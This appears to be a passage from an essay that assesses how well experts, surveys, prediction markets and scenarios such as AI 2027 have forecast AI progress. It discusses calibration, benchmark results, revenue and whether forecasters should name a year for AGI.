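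The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, which allows more frequent checks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts and their early forecasts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. About half of the total variation in the experts' answers came from disagreement between them and about half from each expert's own uncertainty, much as in the earlier example of three experts.

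A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, came in November 2026 with the help of AI. The panel's 60% forecast for a solution before 2040 allowed for this, but other forecasts fared worse. Todd reports that in December 2024 the median answer among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. Todd had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance for that year. About one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen, so this miss is weak evidence on its own, but all three forecasts erred toward expecting slower progress.

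The panel's newest published results on timelines come from April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to predict the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

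The experts' figure implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's original estimate. At the faster recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the record would reach about seven and a half hours by the end of December. So the median expert was in effect predicting a return to the older trend. Todd predicted six hours, and in October that seemed on track.

Todd did worse on other questions the panel asked in August 2025. He expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most of the other panellists forecast lower scores than he did on both benchmarks. In total, three of the five outcomes fell within Todd's intervals, and in the other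 two, progress was much faster than he forecast. A sample of five can't show much about calibration. Someone with perfectly calibrated 80% intervals would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%, but when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, it is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

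### Forecasts that came too early

The opposite error, predicting AI too early, has a longer history. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. More than a third predicted that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts, and predictions current in 2012 closely resembled those that had already failed.

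Recent examples come mostly from prominent people. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven public predictions, five of them settled by September. Only one came true, the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
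- Dario Amodei's, that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025
- Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

This small site picks the loudest predictions it can find, and those are probably bolder than average.

Todd judges company leaders more kindly. He thinks that when they said something would happen in six months, a reader who expected it in six to eighteen would have done well. That is compatible with one hit in five, because a prediction that comes true a year late is a miss on the ledger but only a modest error to Todd. For someone forecasting a date, how late a prediction came true matters more than whether it was scored a hit or a miss.

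Hit rates alone also can't show whether forecasters were well calibrated. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its yearly predictions made since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half. Its authors were well calibrated if they thought each prediction had about an even chance, but badly overconfident if they were 80% sure of each. The report doesn't give a probability for each prediction, so readers can't check.

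*AI 2027* has received the most detailed grading, from its own authors. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software fixes, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The leading company's value reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

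The 65% depends on how the graders combined the results. They averaged over categories because they think computing power is less central to the pace of AI than the other measures are. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew as expected, so averaging over all fifteen gives a higher figure, 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. An error in a graph the graders had published also affected one of the comparisons. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 66% of the pace shown in the original graph, but at 104% of the pace in the corrected version.

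AI 2027, published in April 2025, has AI taking over its own development during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. The forecasters calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace this would take 32 to 51 months, giving a date between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

By August the graders had raised their estimate of the pace to 70–90%. Todd considers this one of the most accurate forecasting records, even though the story was meant as a fast scenario. The story underestimated revenue. It had the largest company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. After METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the story. A grade for a whole scenario can therefore hide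 large errors in opposite directions.

### One year ahead

At the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast that year's progress, and 421 did. Many were in the early part of a career in AI. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
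|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

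The crowd's benchmark forecasts were close twice, too low twice and too high once, so they show no consistent bias, unlike the other records. Forecasters who guessed too low on Cybench often hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, or thought companies would be reluctant to report a high score for hacking.

The revenue forecast was the worst miss, partly because the survey supplied an outdated starting figure. The correct figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to only double or triple, when it actually grew 4.8 times. Even with the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only $19 billion.

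The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show that the forecasters were poorly calibrated, but they did better when they could extrapolate a trend than when they had to judge what AI's abilities would lead to.

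Older surveys suggest that the tendency to forecast AI progress too late may be fairly recent. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, which looks back on the 2016 survey of 352 researchers, Alexander joked that the only people who saw the AI revolution coming were those who had been asked about it in the survey. Readers who scored the survey's shorter-range milestones found that the forecasts were only slightly better than guessing and showed no clear tendency to be too early or too late.

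### Whether skill at short-range questions carries over

Accuracy in forecasting next year's benchmarks would matter more if it predicted accuracy about when superhuman AI will arrive. So far, there is little sign that forecasters who give early dates differ in benchmark accuracy from those who give later ones. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected them later, but the two groups scored about equally well. The group with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be luck.

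Epoch AI points out that people with long timelines don't necessarily forecast low benchmark scores. Lifland and Erdil differ mainly over how much can be inferred from benchmarks about real work, so both could predict next year's scores perfectly and still disagree by a decade about AGI. Epoch AI also quotes Dwarkesh Patel, who said that models become impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. The survey results broadly support this, except that revenue, which is some measure of usefulness, grew faster than either camp expected.

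In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of the probability of various catastrophes by 2100. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Someone could score well on those by predicting no change, so they did little to distinguish able forecasters from others. Only some of the 38 questions were about AI.

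Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argued that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-range questions, partly because people become excellent through feedback. Election forecasters get feedback after every election, but nobody has yet received any on a thirty-year AI forecast made with current methods.

AI forecasting systems provide a cleaner test of whether skill transfers, because researchers can ask them any number of questions. Alexander reports that these systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions about the news. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as "if this happens, how likely is that?" The experts Alexander spoke to think the systems are still behind top superforecasters on such questions.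 Timelines are often conditional, for example on nobody slowing AI development. Alexander also calls AI an anomaly, a field in which forecasting methods that work well elsewhere keep predicting progress that is too slow, although some of the experts deny that there is a problem.

A poor record on short-range forecasts can still undermine a long-range forecast if both rest on the same premise. Someone who expected AGI in 2070 because they thought benchmark scores would rise slowly no longer has that reason. The fast rise in scores weakens Erdil's forecast much less, because he expects long delays between high scores and full automation. Using a track record to discount a late date therefore requires knowing why the forecaster chose that date.

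### Correcting for the last error

Forecasters who have repeatedly underestimated AI should arguably move their dates earlier, because a consistent pattern of past errors is evidence about their current forecasts. The underestimates appear in several groups, on several benchmarks and in revenue, and Cotra's report also underestimated progress in algorithms. Yudkowsky, as described earlier, revised his dates because of a consistent pattern in his own past errors, though he moved them later.

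The argument against a further correction is that most of Todd's misses may have one cause. He was unsure whether the faster trend would continue, and it did. If so, he should raise his estimate of the rate of progress only once, and he had done so by the end of 2025. Also moving his dates earlier because he "tends to be too slow" would count the same surprise twice. His latest forecast, that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, may turn out to be too high.

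The date of scoring also affects the result. A forecast that AI will reach 32% by December is shown to be too low as soon as AI passes 32%, perhaps in March, while a forecast of 99% can't be shown to be too high until December. A count made in October therefore overstates the share of errors that were too low, although a forecast of 32% is still wrong when the score is already 94%.

Even a real error about the rate of progress only partly carries over to the date. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in ten years, with four years until AI masters the benchmarks and six more until it can do messy real work. If benchmark progress is twice as fast as expected, the total falls to eight years. It falls to five only if the second stage is also twice as fast, and the records above contain little evidence about that.

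So how much to correct a forecast depends on what the forecaster has already taken into account. In spring 2026 the median panellist's forecast of time horizons still implied the old doubling time, more than a year after the trend had sped up. Readers have good reason to adjust that forecast upwards, and to suspect that the panel's AGI date of 2050 is somewhat too late if it rests on the same assumption. The AI Futures Project already includes the faster trend in its model, and progress in 2025 was slower than its own story had predicted, so there is little reason to correct its forecasts further for being "always too slow".

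### Metaculus and predictable changes of mind

Ord's figures for Metaculus look like an especially embarrassing case. Within five years, the average forecast of AGI fell from about fifty years away to about five. Five years of that fall are due to the passage of time, and the rest is because the expected date moved forty years earlier, from around 2070 to around 2030 if the period began in 2020.

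Rational forecasters can change their minds a great deal, but they can't expect their probabilities to rise or fall on average. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Say a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance but is 80% sure that next month's new models will raise this to 30%. Even if the forecast would otherwise fall to zero, the average is 0.8 × 30%, or 24%. The forecast should already be at least 24%, because the forecaster has evidence that they aren't using.

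The rule allows upward and downward moves to differ in likelihood and size. Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster gave a 10% chance that simply scaling up existing methods would produce AGI in 2030, and a 90% chance that it would fail and AGI would come in 2075. The average date is 2070.5, about fifty years away. If it would be clear by 2025 which was true, there was a 90% chance that the date would move four and a half years later and a 10% chance that it would move forty and a half years earlier. The expected change was zero, so the forecaster had no reason to move the date beforehand. If scaling worked, the forecaster's expected wait would fall from fifty years to five in five years, as it did on Metaculus, even though the forecaster had made no mistake.

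A single large move therefore doesn't prove that anyone was irrational, but it can be evidence of it, because large moves should be rare. A forecaster who obeys the rule and gives an event 5% has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever giving it 50% or more, since otherwise the average of the later probabilities would exceed 5%. If someone's low forecasts in unrelated fields often rose that far, they were probably too low to begin with. But Metaculus's forecasts of AGI are only one case, and they moved because of a few related discoveries about language models.

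A long run of small moves in one direction is more suspicious. If each year's revision were as likely to be later as earlier, the chance of five earlier revisions in a row would be 1 in 32. Anyone who noticed such a run and expected it to continue should have moved at once to the date they expected to reach. However, a crowd's average can also drift because different people join it, even if each person's forecasts are consistent.

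The rule holds for probabilities and average dates, but not for medians. In the urn example, someone draws one ball a year, and one ball in ten is marked. As long as no marked ball appears, the median wait stays at seven years, so the median *date* moves a year later every year. An AGI forecaster can likewise know that the median date will keep moving later until AGI arrives, without making an error. A wait that never seems to shrink, like the 15 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala found so often, therefore does not prove that a forecaster is irrational. But when different people keep giving that wait over sixty years, it is more likely to be a habit.

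Other forecasters have revised their views in both directions. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier in April 2026. Participants on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel twice rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that puts electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.9 to 8.1 and the superforecasters' from 7.5 to 7.9. Although participants were following the same news, 15% raised their ratings by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by that much.

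### Whether to name a year

Yudkowsky has refused to take part in much of this forecasting. In his 2021 dialogue on biological anchors, he called naming particular years harmful to clear thinking. He feared that any probabilities he stated would be worse than the intuitions behind them, and that he would then rely on them. He also thought dwelling on timelines was bad for people's mental health. But he accepted that his behaviour revealed a median estimate well before 2050.

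Some of the evidence supports his view. Many researchers probably make up a date when surveyed, and other people then quote it as expert opinion. Newspapers treated the year in the title of *AI 2027* as its central estimate. Once a number is public, others copy it, which makes forecasts seem to agree more than they do.

But a forecaster who won't give numbers is hard to hold to account. If AGI arrives in 2028, "well before 2050" will have been right, but so will almost every other forecast of a short timeline. A 90% chance spread evenly over the years from 2027 to 2050 comes to under 4% a year, so someone who had given 2028 a 15% chance would deserve four times as much credit. Yudkowsky could fairly object that he never spread it evenly, but without his distribution nobody can say how much credit he should get.

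A forecast that gives only a year is not much easier to check. "AGI in 2027" can't be scored without a definition and a probability, and even with both it will yield one result. Yudkowsky's claim that AI would have no fire alarm named no year, but people can still compare it with events. They can do the same with his expectation that opinion would hardly move until very near the end. *AI 2027* was so easy to grade because it predicted details along the way, such as revenue in a given month or a benchmark score by the middle of a given year. Less than a year after publication, the forecasters could use these details to find that progress was running at 65% of the pace they had predicted, and they changed their forecasts in response.

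Giving such near-term figures partly answers Yudkowsky's objection. A forecaster who distrusts their own feeling about 2035 may still have a sound idea of next year's time horizon or revenue, and will soon find out if they don't. That won't settle when AGI will arrive, since a forecaster can get every near-term figure right and still misjudge what follows from them. For the date itself, readers can ask for the probability that AGI arrives by each of two or three widely spaced years. They can score those probabilities later, and the forecaster doesn't have to claim to know the exact year.
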